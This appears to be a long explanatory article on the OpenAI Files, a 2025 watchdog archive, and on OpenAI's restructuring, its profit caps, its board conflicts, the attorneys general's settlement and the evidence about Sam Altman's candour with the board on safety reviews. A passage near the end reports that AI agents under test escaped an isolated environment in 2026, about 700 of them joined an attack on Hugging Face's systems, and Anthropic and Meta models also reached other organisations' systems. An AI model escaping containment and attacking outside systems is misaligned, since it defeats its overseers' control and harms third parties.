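# The OpenAI Files: The 2025 Archive on OpenAI's Governance, Leadership and Safety Culture

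## What are the OpenAI Files, and who made them?

The OpenAI Files is a website about the governance, leadership and safety practices of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Two American nonprofits, The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project, published it on 18 June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to change its legal structure. The interactive site has more than 50 pages and 10,000 words, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). It cites more than 200 sources. Journalists, former employees or OpenAI itself had already made most of the material public.

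*The OpenAI Files* (2025), or the Files for short, has four parts. In the part on restructuring, the Files argues that OpenAI's plans would weaken the legal duties it took on as a charity. A part called "CEO Integrity" is about Sam Altman, the chief executive. The part on transparency and safety includes the contracts that barred departing employees from criticising the company, and the last part covers conflicts of interest among executives and directors. The Files also includes statements from former insiders, among them Mira Murati, once the chief technology officer, and Jan Leike, who ran the work on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. A list of reforms, "A Vision for Change", is grouped under responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. The main demands were that OpenAI keep its limits on investors' profits, put its mission first, and accept oversight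 strong enough to hold it to earlier promises.

### OpenAI's structure up to June 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity. AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, to the charity's stated purpose.

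Building large AI systems needed far more money than donors were giving, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm with capped returns. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of both organizations and used that power in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, who was back in the job within a week. Investors reportedly disliked an arrangement that let a charity's board remove the company's chief executive so suddenly.

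In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have given up control. After months of criticism, OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 and promised that the nonprofit would keep control. The OpenAI Files, published six weeks later, cast doubt on whether that promise meant much in practice.

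The timing mattered because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not yet decided whether to let the restructuring go ahead. These are the states' chief legal officers, they supervise charities, and either could have tried to block it. A group of critics that included former OpenAI employees had already petitioned them, in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, to stop the restructuring and protect the nonprofit's control. So a report in June 2025 had a small and specific audience that could still act on it, besides the general public. (OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, and the nonprofit came out of it with a 26% stake, as Fortune (2026) reported.)

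At the launch, Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said the nonprofit structure creates "a legal obligation to every reader of this report". This is legally imprecise, because members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose. The attorneys general do it on their behalf, which is a large part of why their decision carried so much weight.

### Two very different watchdogs

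Johnston founded The Midas Project in 2024 after working at The Humane League, which campaigns for farm animals, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. He was still its only employee in August 2025, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

Johnston wanted to apply a method from the animal movement to AI companies. Small groups in that movement have won changes from much larger companies by threatening their reputations. He explained the idea in late 2024 on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations, and acknowledged that it had achieved little so far. One campaign had pressed an AI coding startup to test its models for dangerous capabilities. The startup published an acceptable use policy, which does not amount to such testing. Johnston thought companies ignore these campaigns until the group behind them is big enough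 to threaten their image. He also warned that his approach might polarise staff at AI companies and put them off safety concerns altogether. By then Midas had co-led a petition against OpenAI over its drift from its nonprofit mission and built a tool for tracking changes in AI companies' safety policies. The Files grew out of the same interests but were a much larger project.

The Tech Oversight Project is older and better funded. It started in Washington in January 2022 to push antitrust bills through Congress, beginning with the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop the big platforms from favouring their own products. PYMNTS reported at the time that its executive director, Sacha Haworth, wanted "a direct counterweight" to lobby groups funded by large technology companies. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups, details her earlier work for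 Democratic Party campaign bodies and candidates.

The Tech Oversight Project's *About Us* advertises the group's "aggressive media tactics" and names Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon as the companies with too much power. OpenAI was a late addition to that list. Tech Oversight is much larger than its partner, Midas. Three full-time Tech Oversight officers earned a combined $493,000 or so in 2024, according to the tax filing in Grantable's *The Tech Oversight Project*. Midas took in less than $75,000 in total that year.

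### How Johnston compiled it

According to The Verge, Johnston had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent the last month before publication working on the report. He used corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters, press reports and social media posts. Field later reported that the source material also included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and other people close to the company. These conversations presumably helped him judge which published accounts to trust and where to look next, but readers can't check them.

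The home page of the OpenAI Files shows how useful compiling public material can be. Under the labels "Then" and "Now", it compares two of OpenAI's own statements. In March 2019, OpenAI wrote that it had designed the capped-profit company to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024, it described a corporation that has to "balance shareholder interests, stakeholder interests, and a public benefit interest". Both statements were already public, but reading them together makes it clear that the mission no longer came first and was now one of several interests to balance. The comparison doesn't rely on anonymous sources.

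A compilation can also connect facts reported in separate news stories. Johnston and his partners charted OpenAI's corporate structure and Altman's personal investments, including those in companies that do business with OpenAI or might. The Verge calls both charts the nonprofits' "best guess", which is fair, since OpenAI is a private company and publishes neither. The charts go further beyond their sources than the rest of the archive, so they are where its makers could most easily have introduced mistakes of their own.

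Compiling claims doesn't make any of them better supported than it was where it first appeared. Even two hundred sources may rest on fewer witnesses, because newspapers often interview the same people and follow up one another's stories. The home page gives special prominence to three departed leaders, Murati, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder. Leike's statement comes from a post on X, while Murati's and Sutskever's both come from The Atlantic, dated 15 May 2025. If The Atlantic misreported those two statements, the Files would have them wrong too, however many other sources they cite.

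The OpenAI Files also has a selection problem, because it was meant to gather "documented concerns" and so leaves out contented employees. At the launch, its makers spoke of testimony from "dozens of ex-employees". That is enough to show that the complaints went well beyond one or two people with a grudge, but not how common they were among everyone who had worked there.

Johnston collected press reports for the Files, some of which drew on confidential documents, but the project as a whole was not a leak. Some coverage made it sound like one. The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* (2025) described the site as a compilation of "internal documents", and *Can OpenAI Still Be Trusted?* (Creators AI and Aqel, 2025) promised readers "leaked docs". In May 2024, for instance, Vox reported on an agreement, seen by its reporter, that forbade departing OpenAI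 staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. *The OpenAI Files* reproduced a passage from that article a year later, and Johnston's contribution was to put it alongside the other material.

### An archive or a campaign?

Johnston told The Verge that he and his partners were doing "an archival project". He said they were showing what OpenAI had been like and what it was like now, and "asking the reader to draw their own conclusions".

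The Tech Oversight Project's press release from the same day, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), is hard to reconcile with that. In it, Haworth accused Altman of self-dealing and of refusing to spend money on making OpenAI's products safe, and said the research showed that he had "repeatedly lied to board members". She added that OpenAI was "putting lives at risk", and called on lawmakers and regulators to treat the company as warily as they had learned to treat the rest of Big Tech. OpenAI declined The Verge's request for comment on the report.

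A division of labour between a careful researcher and a Washington press operation doesn't quite explain this, because the site's text also takes sides. Its makers write as people who have already drawn their conclusions. On the home page, they call the restructuring "the final unmasking of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth". They also describe an organisation in crisis and a chief executive who "seems to embody the same contradictions" as the company.

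Johnston's description fits the documents much better than it fits the commentary around them. The home page gives dates and publications for its quotations and links to the originals, so a sceptical reader can skip the commentary and read those instead. The Files are probably best treated as a campaigner's brief with unusually good references. Campaigners can be right, and Johnston had always been open about being one.

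### Who paid for it

On its home page, The OpenAI Files declares "complete editorial independence" and states that it received no money, direction or help from Elon Musk or any competitor of OpenAI, naming Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Musk's company xAI. Critics of groups like its makers tend to worry more broadly that they depend on donations from people who got rich in technology and may have interests of their own. The Decoder reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, raised a version of this concern about several small nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, asking who was "really funding them".

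In late 2024, Midas's funding came mostly from individual donors, whom Johnston did not name. Its biggest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for wealthy donors. Midas had asked for much more, and Johnston was still looking for the remaining $119,000. Some larger funders had told the group that its adversarial work carried too much legal and reputational risk for them.

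The money in that round came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists him as the source of the Midas grant. Twelve outside advisers rated the applications, and Tallinn made the final decision on the amounts. The Midas grant was less than 0.2% of the nearly $20 million in the round. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does not list Midas, though it includes most but not all of that year's recommendations.

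Tallinn is also an investor in Anthropic, one of the competitors that the makers name in their statement, and led its first large funding round in 2021. This doesn't contradict the literal wording of the statement, because a private gift from a shareholder isn't support from the company, and the grant was for Midas's general costs, with no mention of OpenAI. But Johnston, the main author, had written that Midas could pay for little beyond his own salary. The grant therefore probably helped, in a small way, to keep him in work, and he spent some of his working time collecting the material for the Files.

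Nothing in the grant records suggests that Anthropic commissioned an attack on OpenAI, and Johnston had named the grant openly on Manifund. Still, the makers could have addressed the question with one more sentence on the home page, and they did not. The group's gift policy has the same gap. Its fundraising page, *The Midas Project*, rules out direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries the group monitors, and gifts from those companies' leaders, but has no rule about their investors. Tallinn did not come up when Field interviewed Johnston about funding in October 2025. Johnston responded instead to the suspicion that Musk was behind him, pointing to his tax filing and joking that Musk would have to be "very thrifty".

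Tech Oversight depends more clearly on technology fortunes. When it launched in 2022, most of its money came from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, and from the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, a nonprofit led by the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes. An Omidyar Network grant list confirms that it funded Tech Oversight, with a grant of $150,000 in December 2023. Three days before approving that grant, the network had approved $400,000 for Economic Security Project Action, so the two backers' money was not entirely separate. The evidence for the Economic Security Project's own contribution to Tech Oversight is press coverage from 2022. The Omidyar list ends in March 2024, so it does not cover 2025, the year of the Files.

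Tech Oversight describes itself as "proudly supported by everyday people". It takes small donations through its website, but if its funding was still similar to what it was in 2022, that description overstates their role. Neither Omidyar nor Hughes is an OpenAI competitor. Hughes had called for the breakup of Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is on the list of competitors in the makers' statement. Tech Oversight had campaigned against Meta and Google for three years before it turned to OpenAI.

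## What do the Files say about the restructuring, and what came of their demands?

*The OpenAI Files* makes three claims about the restructuring, and readers can check most of them against documents. The first is that OpenAI planned to remove the limit on investors' returns. The second is that the nonprofit would keep control in name, but its board might lose the authority it needed to hold the company to its mission. The third is that investors had pressed for the change by making their money conditional on it.

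By June 2025 OpenAI had confirmed that it would remove the limit and that investors had set conditions. The claim about control was a forecast, because OpenAI and the attorneys general were still negotiating the terms.

### What was the profit cap worth?

In TechCrunch's 2019 example of the cap, an investor who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest.

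Only the first round of investors had the 100x cap. That round included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures but not Microsoft, according to Fortune (2019). OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors, according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. So the Files are right that 100x was the maximum, but much of the money invested in OpenAI by 2025 presumably had lower caps.

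OpenAI also seems to have loosened the cap well before it proposed to abolish it. The Economist's *Non-profit motives* mentions a rule change under which the cap would rise by 20% a year starting in 2025. The Information reported the same in 2023, and the forum post notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged it. The press reports don't make clear whether the increases compound. If they do, 100x becomes 120x after one year, 249x after five and about 619x after ten, and the investor with $10 million could then take out $6.19 billion instead of $1 billion. If OpenAI instead added 20% of the original cap each year, the multiple after ten years would be 300x. An investor who reached a compounding cap could still collect 20% more every year, a very good return by stock market standards.

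Whether the nonprofit lost money by giving up the caps on investors' returns depends on OpenAI's value and on how much the caps would have grown. thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, which criticizes the deal, cites an estimate by the finance columnist Matt Levine that the old caps went up to about $272 billion. If that was the most all investors together could take, and the nonprofit would have received everything above it, the nonprofit's share would have been $228 billion at a valuation of $500 billion, roughly OpenAI's when the deal closed. The nonprofit instead received ordinary stock, 26% of the company at closing, which was worth $130 billion at that valuation. Under these assumptions, the nonprofit was better off with the caps if OpenAI was worth more than about $370 billion. If the caps had grown by 20% a year for ten years, that threshold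 would have risen to about $2.3 trillion.

This arithmetic is crude because it counts a valuation as distributable profit and leaves out the new investors OpenAI would have needed. Still, it suggests that the nonprofit gave up a great deal if OpenAI succeeds spectacularly, but may have gained in more ordinary outcomes.

### Control without the same duty

Under the old structure, the board that controlled OpenAI owed its duty to the mission alone, and OpenAI told investors that this duty took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Under the new structure, a separate board would run the public benefit corporation, and its directors would have to balance the mission against other interests. The nonprofit could replace those directors, but while in office they could lawfully sacrifice some of the mission for profit.

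After OpenAI revised its plan in May 2025, Not For Private Gain concluded that the mission would still not come ahead of profit "by default" and that OpenAI would have to write that priority into the new company's documents. Altman's quick return after the board fired him in 2023 also gave critics a practical reason to doubt that the power to hire and fire would be enough to protect the mission.

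OpenAI's case for the change is mostly about money. It argued that the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with a minority stake, would open the way to billions of dollars in investment (ProMarket, 2025). In May 2025, the company also defended dropping the caps, writing in *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025) that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many successful AGI companies.

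If many companies share the market, few investors will ever reach their caps, so removing the caps should hardly matter, yet investors evidently thought it did. They may have been betting on enormous returns, or they may have wanted ordinary shares that they could value and sell. It is hard to tell which from outside.

The fullest statement is OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, ten days after the May announcement. They were answering a petition from a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. They wrote that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion, while many potential investors had declined to put money into OpenAI because of its unusual structure. The money it did raise, they said, was "conditioned on near-term structure changes". The lawyers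 also stressed that the nonprofit alone would appoint the new company's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. In exchange for its old rights to profits, it would get a large block of shares and quicker access to cash.

Both sides agree that investors set conditions. Johnston and his partners call this the kind of influence that the original structure was meant to prevent, while OpenAI treats it as a fact about the market that its mission required it to accept. The disagreement depends largely on whether the mission requires OpenAI itself to be at the frontier. The lawyers quote a line to that effect from OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. But the Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. That commitment makes little sense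 if only OpenAI's own success counts.

### Directors' outside interests

OpenAI's 2019 rules allowed only a minority of directors to own part of the capped-profit company, and barred those directors from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. *The OpenAI Files* instead examines directors' interests in other companies that gain from doing business with OpenAI. It questions whether these directors are really independent, and notes that OpenAI had announced no recusals from the decision on restructuring.

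Directors can recuse themselves without announcing it. But OpenAI later wrote in *Our structure* that the board had approved the terms unanimously, on the advice of independent financial advisers. That makes it less likely that many directors recused themselves, although a vote can be unanimous even if some directors don't take part.

Several OpenAI directors run companies that buy from OpenAI or invest in AI. Bret Taylor, the chair, is chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots for businesses using OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi heads Global Infrastructure Partners, a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Not For Private Gain (2026) lists these ties and adds two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, whose companies are also OpenAI customers. By its count,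 six of the ten directors at that time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

When Taylor launched Sierra, he told Fortune (2024) that he saw no inherent conflict and promised to recuse himself wherever Sierra and OpenAI might overlap. It is debatable whether that promise covers a restructuring, which could affect every company built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the board had strengthened its conflict of interest policy after November 2023.

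The makers' "best guess" at Altman's portfolio, as The Verge describes it, includes the fusion company Helion Energy, Retro Biosciences, Reddit, Stripe, Rewind AI and Rain AI. All six supposedly have overlapping business with OpenAI, but that can mean anything from a signed partnership to possible acquisition talks. Not For Private Gain repeats the claim for Helion and Retro but refers readers to the Files for documentation, so it is not independent confirmation.

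The Files also accuse Altman of playing down his financial interest in OpenAI. He had said he had none, but according to the Files, much of his $1.6 billion fortune was invested in OpenAI's partners. Both statements could be true, since someone with no shares in OpenAI can still profit from its contracts with companies they invest in. That is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that any particular contract was improper.

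### The demands and the settlement

The OpenAI Files called for responsible governance, meaning continued nonprofit control, careful risk management and oversight that could hold OpenAI to its commitments. On ethical leadership, they called for unusually strict vetting of leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest, and a new investigation of Altman. On shared benefits, they called for binding commitments to spread the gains from AI widely, with the profit caps as the main example.

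In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring, in return for written commitments. The terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

| What the makers of the Files wanted | What the settlement left in place |
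|---|---|
| Caps on investors' returns | No caps. The nonprofit holds about 26% in ordinary stock, with more to come if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
| The mission ahead of profit | Only the mission counts on safety and security; on other matters directors balance it with other interests |
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, can remove them, and must approve a sale or a change of mission |
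| Strong oversight | A nonprofit committee can halt the release of AI models; the attorneys general get advance notice of major changes |
| Vetting of leaders and conflicts | A majority of independent directors, with the company's own board judging who is independent; no new investigation of Altman |

The safety provision is the biggest improvement on the May plan. On safety and security issues, directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This almost completely answers the Files' legal objection on those issues, but the memorandum doesn't define a safety issue, so it is unclear which decisions the provision covers. For example, giving testers six weeks with a new model instead of two is both a safety decision and a decision about when to start selling.

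The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but almost all the nonprofit's other directors sat on both boards when the deal closed, so they were largely supervising themselves. Both states therefore required that, within a year, a second director serve only the nonprofit.

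The attorneys general gained more information than power. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, and California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum doesn't include a veto, so an attorney general who opposed the change would have to go to court to stop it.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal's financial terms. California relied in part on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. After a funding round in March 2026, Not For Private Gain estimated that the stake might have shrunk to 22.3% of the company but risen in value to about $190 billion. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* called the settlement a relative win on governance and "an enormous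 loss on the profit caps". That seems about right, though the reported 20% growth makes the size of the loss less certain than critics tend to assume.

### Has the nonprofit used its powers?

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested two model delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said there had been no pushback. He was describing his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models he meant or why they worried him. But he was testifying at a trial, and his account contradicts the idea that the committee has no effect in practice.

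Taylor's testimony at the same trial is less encouraging. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have meant only that the nonprofit doesn't run experiments. But the nonprofit's hiring fits his description. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone was employed to help the committee's part-time members oversee the company.

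That review covers 20 commitments. It rates five as met and eight as presumably met, the latter mostly because nothing public suggests otherwise. It rates three as "potentially noncompliant" and the rest as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The reviewers have long opposed the restructuring, but they do not declare any outright breach.

Their most serious doubt concerns the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on the platform's systems. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

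Not For Private Gain argues that only the mission was supposed to count in these decisions. But a bad decision doesn't prove that anyone put profit first, and the provision binds directors, while employees seem to have made these decisions. By September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes, though it did say the committee would oversee the investigation that followed. OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious, but models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, so OpenAI's governance can't be the whole explanation.

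California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served an investigative subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The suit alleges that OpenAI's development of dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Neither claim depends on OpenAI having a nonprofit parent. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

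In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He became the second Foundation director who does not also sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano helped develop a key method for training language models from human feedback while working at OpenAI, and left in 2021. On joining the Foundation's board, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

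Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition. California's memorandum calls for "at least one current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which, read literally, means someone who was already a director in October 2025. Bonta may well not mind, since a newcomer with Christiano's views is probably a better check on the company than an existing director would be.

### Did the Files influence the settlement?

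No public evidence shows that the Files influenced the restructuring. OpenAI made its largest concession, the promise of continued nonprofit control, before Johnston published them. Jennings, who had opened her review in October 2024, attributes that reversal to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta.

Many others were pushing in the same direction, including the petitioners and Musk, who was already suing OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's own advisory commission called the technology "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* (2025).

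The Files' most specific demand, to keep the profit caps, failed. The Files are more likely to have influenced the safety provision, because the attorneys general were still negotiating after they came out. But other critics had also asked for the mission to come before profit, and neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions the Files.

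## What do the Files say about Sam Altman and safety, and does the evidence hold up?

The claims about Altman's honesty are harder to check than those about the restructuring, because they mostly come from people who worked with him, many of whom spoke anonymously. The exit agreements are an exception, since reporters obtained the contracts.

### The exit agreements

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract banning them from criticizing the company for life. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the contract even by revealing that it existed, risked losing their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

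Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in any of its documents. He also wrote, "I did not know this was happening" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

Vox then published company documents that complicated this denial. One was a letter that told departing employees with vested equity that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep it. Two other executives had signed that letter. Altman's signature was on the incorporation papers of the company that holds employees' equity, and those papers gave OpenAI the power to take equity back.

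In *The OpenAI Files*, Johnston and his partners present Altman's denial alongside his signature and leave readers to infer that he knew. He may have, but chief executives sign a lot of paperwork they haven't read closely. The signature shows only that he approved the power, not that he knew how his staff were using it on departing employees.

Todor Markov, a former employee, was harsher. In an April 2025 filing, in which twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit, he called Altman a "person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about how much he had known (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Markov worked at Anthropic by then.

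OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the Vox reports and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. The company's own documents and its apology confirm that the contracts existed and that they threatened people's equity. Whether Altman's denial was honest is still a matter of opinion.

### A trial that settled none of this

Much of the evidence that has appeared since June 2025 comes from Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever gave a sworn deposition in October 2025, and he and Murati both testified at the trial in Oakland in spring 2026. So did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. The other big addition is a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, for which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed dozens of people, including Altman.

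The court did not decide whether any of the witnesses were right about Altman. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury never reached the merits. The merits concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so even a full verdict might have revealed little about what Altman told his directors. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

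The testimony is still stronger evidence than most of what Johnston had, because the witnesses spoke under oath and lawyers for both sides could question them.

Altman also testified. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and he answered "I think so" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Molo then listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman disagreed with them and attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). This general denial is his answer to all of the claims about the board below. He said he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations.

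### Loopt and Y Combinator

According to the Files, colleagues tried to remove Altman from all three organisations he had led. The first was Loopt, a location-sharing startup, where senior employees reportedly asked the board twice to dismiss him for deceptive and erratic behaviour, but the board kept him. The Wall Street Journal reported the two requests in 2023 without naming the employees.

According to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*, the New Yorker repeated the Loopt story in 2026, saying that employees had complained about a lack of transparency. This makes it more likely that employees did complain, but both publications could easily have spoken to the same few people. It also doesn't show whether the complaints were fair.

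The second organisation was Y Combinator (YC), which funds and advises startups. Johnston and his partners write that its leaders forced Altman out and that people there accused him of being absent and of putting his own enrichment first. YC's leaders say that they did not fire him and only asked him to choose between YC and OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, Altman also maintains that YC never fired him. Paul Graham, a co-founder of YC, also disputed the New Yorker's version. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi, who is very critical of Altman, thinks that Graham's denial does not contradict what the article said.

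The two sides may be describing the same conversation, because an ultimatum to give up one of two jobs can be seen as either pushing someone out or leaving them free to choose.

In 2023, Sutskever sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, in which he wrote that "Sam was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors". He said in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he got this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, so the memo adds almost nothing to the case against YC's own account.

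### Safety approvals

The Files accuse Altman of repeatedly lying to the board and give two examples. In the first, he said OpenAI's lawyers had approved an exception to the company's safety process when they hadn't.

This claim has held up fairly well, because sworn testimony and a written message from around the time now support it. Murati testified that Altman once wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by the internal safety board, Futurism reported. When she checked with the company's general counsel, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression", according to the New Yorker.

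But Murati was an executive, not a director. If the Files are referring to this episode, they wrongly list it among lies to the board.

Sutskever included the same episode in his memo, but his deposition shows that he had little firsthand knowledge of it. All the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Murati, and he had not spoken to the lawyer. He didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had eventually gone through the safety board. He had thought he knew Altman's position on that, but said, "in hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it". He added that nothing he had learned since had changed his view of what happened.

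Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three features of GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. He also failed to tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the required approval. In the New Yorker's version, McCauley was leaving a long board meeting when an employee told her about the India test. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

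Toner had already said publicly in May 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes (Meyer, 2024, *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*). She also said that the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before that release. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she now works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but she and Toner agree on this point.

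This is probably the best-supported claim about Altman in the Files. Murati, Toner and Hilton describe different incidents, so the claim doesn't rest on one story repeated by several outlets. Any one of the incidents could be an honest mistake, since a busy chief executive might well misremember which of three features had passed. It is harder to explain several mistakes that all made OpenAI's oversight look better, or less necessary, than it was. But people who had lost trust in Altman chose these examples, and nobody has published a list of the times he briefed the board correctly.

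### One director's view of another

The second example in the Files is that Altman falsely said one director wanted another off the board. The dispute started in October 2023, when Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman wanted her to leave the board and discussed it with other directors.

At least one director, Sutskever, agreed with Altman for a while. He testified that he had found the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" and had at some point supported asking Toner to leave. Opposition to her was therefore real, but Altman is accused of attributing it to a director who had never expressed it.

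Toner testified that Altman had "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths", and McCauley described "a toxic culture of lying", according to The Ringer (2026). Both are named witnesses with direct knowledge of the board. But this claim depends on people's memories of private conversations, and there doesn't seem to be written evidence comparable to the lawyer's message to Murati.

### Murati and Sutskever

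The home page of *The OpenAI Files* quotes Murati as saying "I don't feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" and Sutskever as saying that Altman isn't "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". As of June 2025, these were private remarks that The Atlantic had reported.

Murati and Sutskever have both since said similar things under oath. Murati testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and that she worried about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and called his conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The Files' quotations from them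 seem to reflect fairly what they thought.

The home page of the Files gives an incomplete picture of what Murati and Sutskever did. It omits Murati's testimony that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and that she pressed the board to justify the firing because she feared the company would blow up. It also omits that Sutskever voted to bring Altman back and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. They may still have doubted him, since a person can think Altman is wrong to lead AGI development and also think that firing him overnight will destroy the company.

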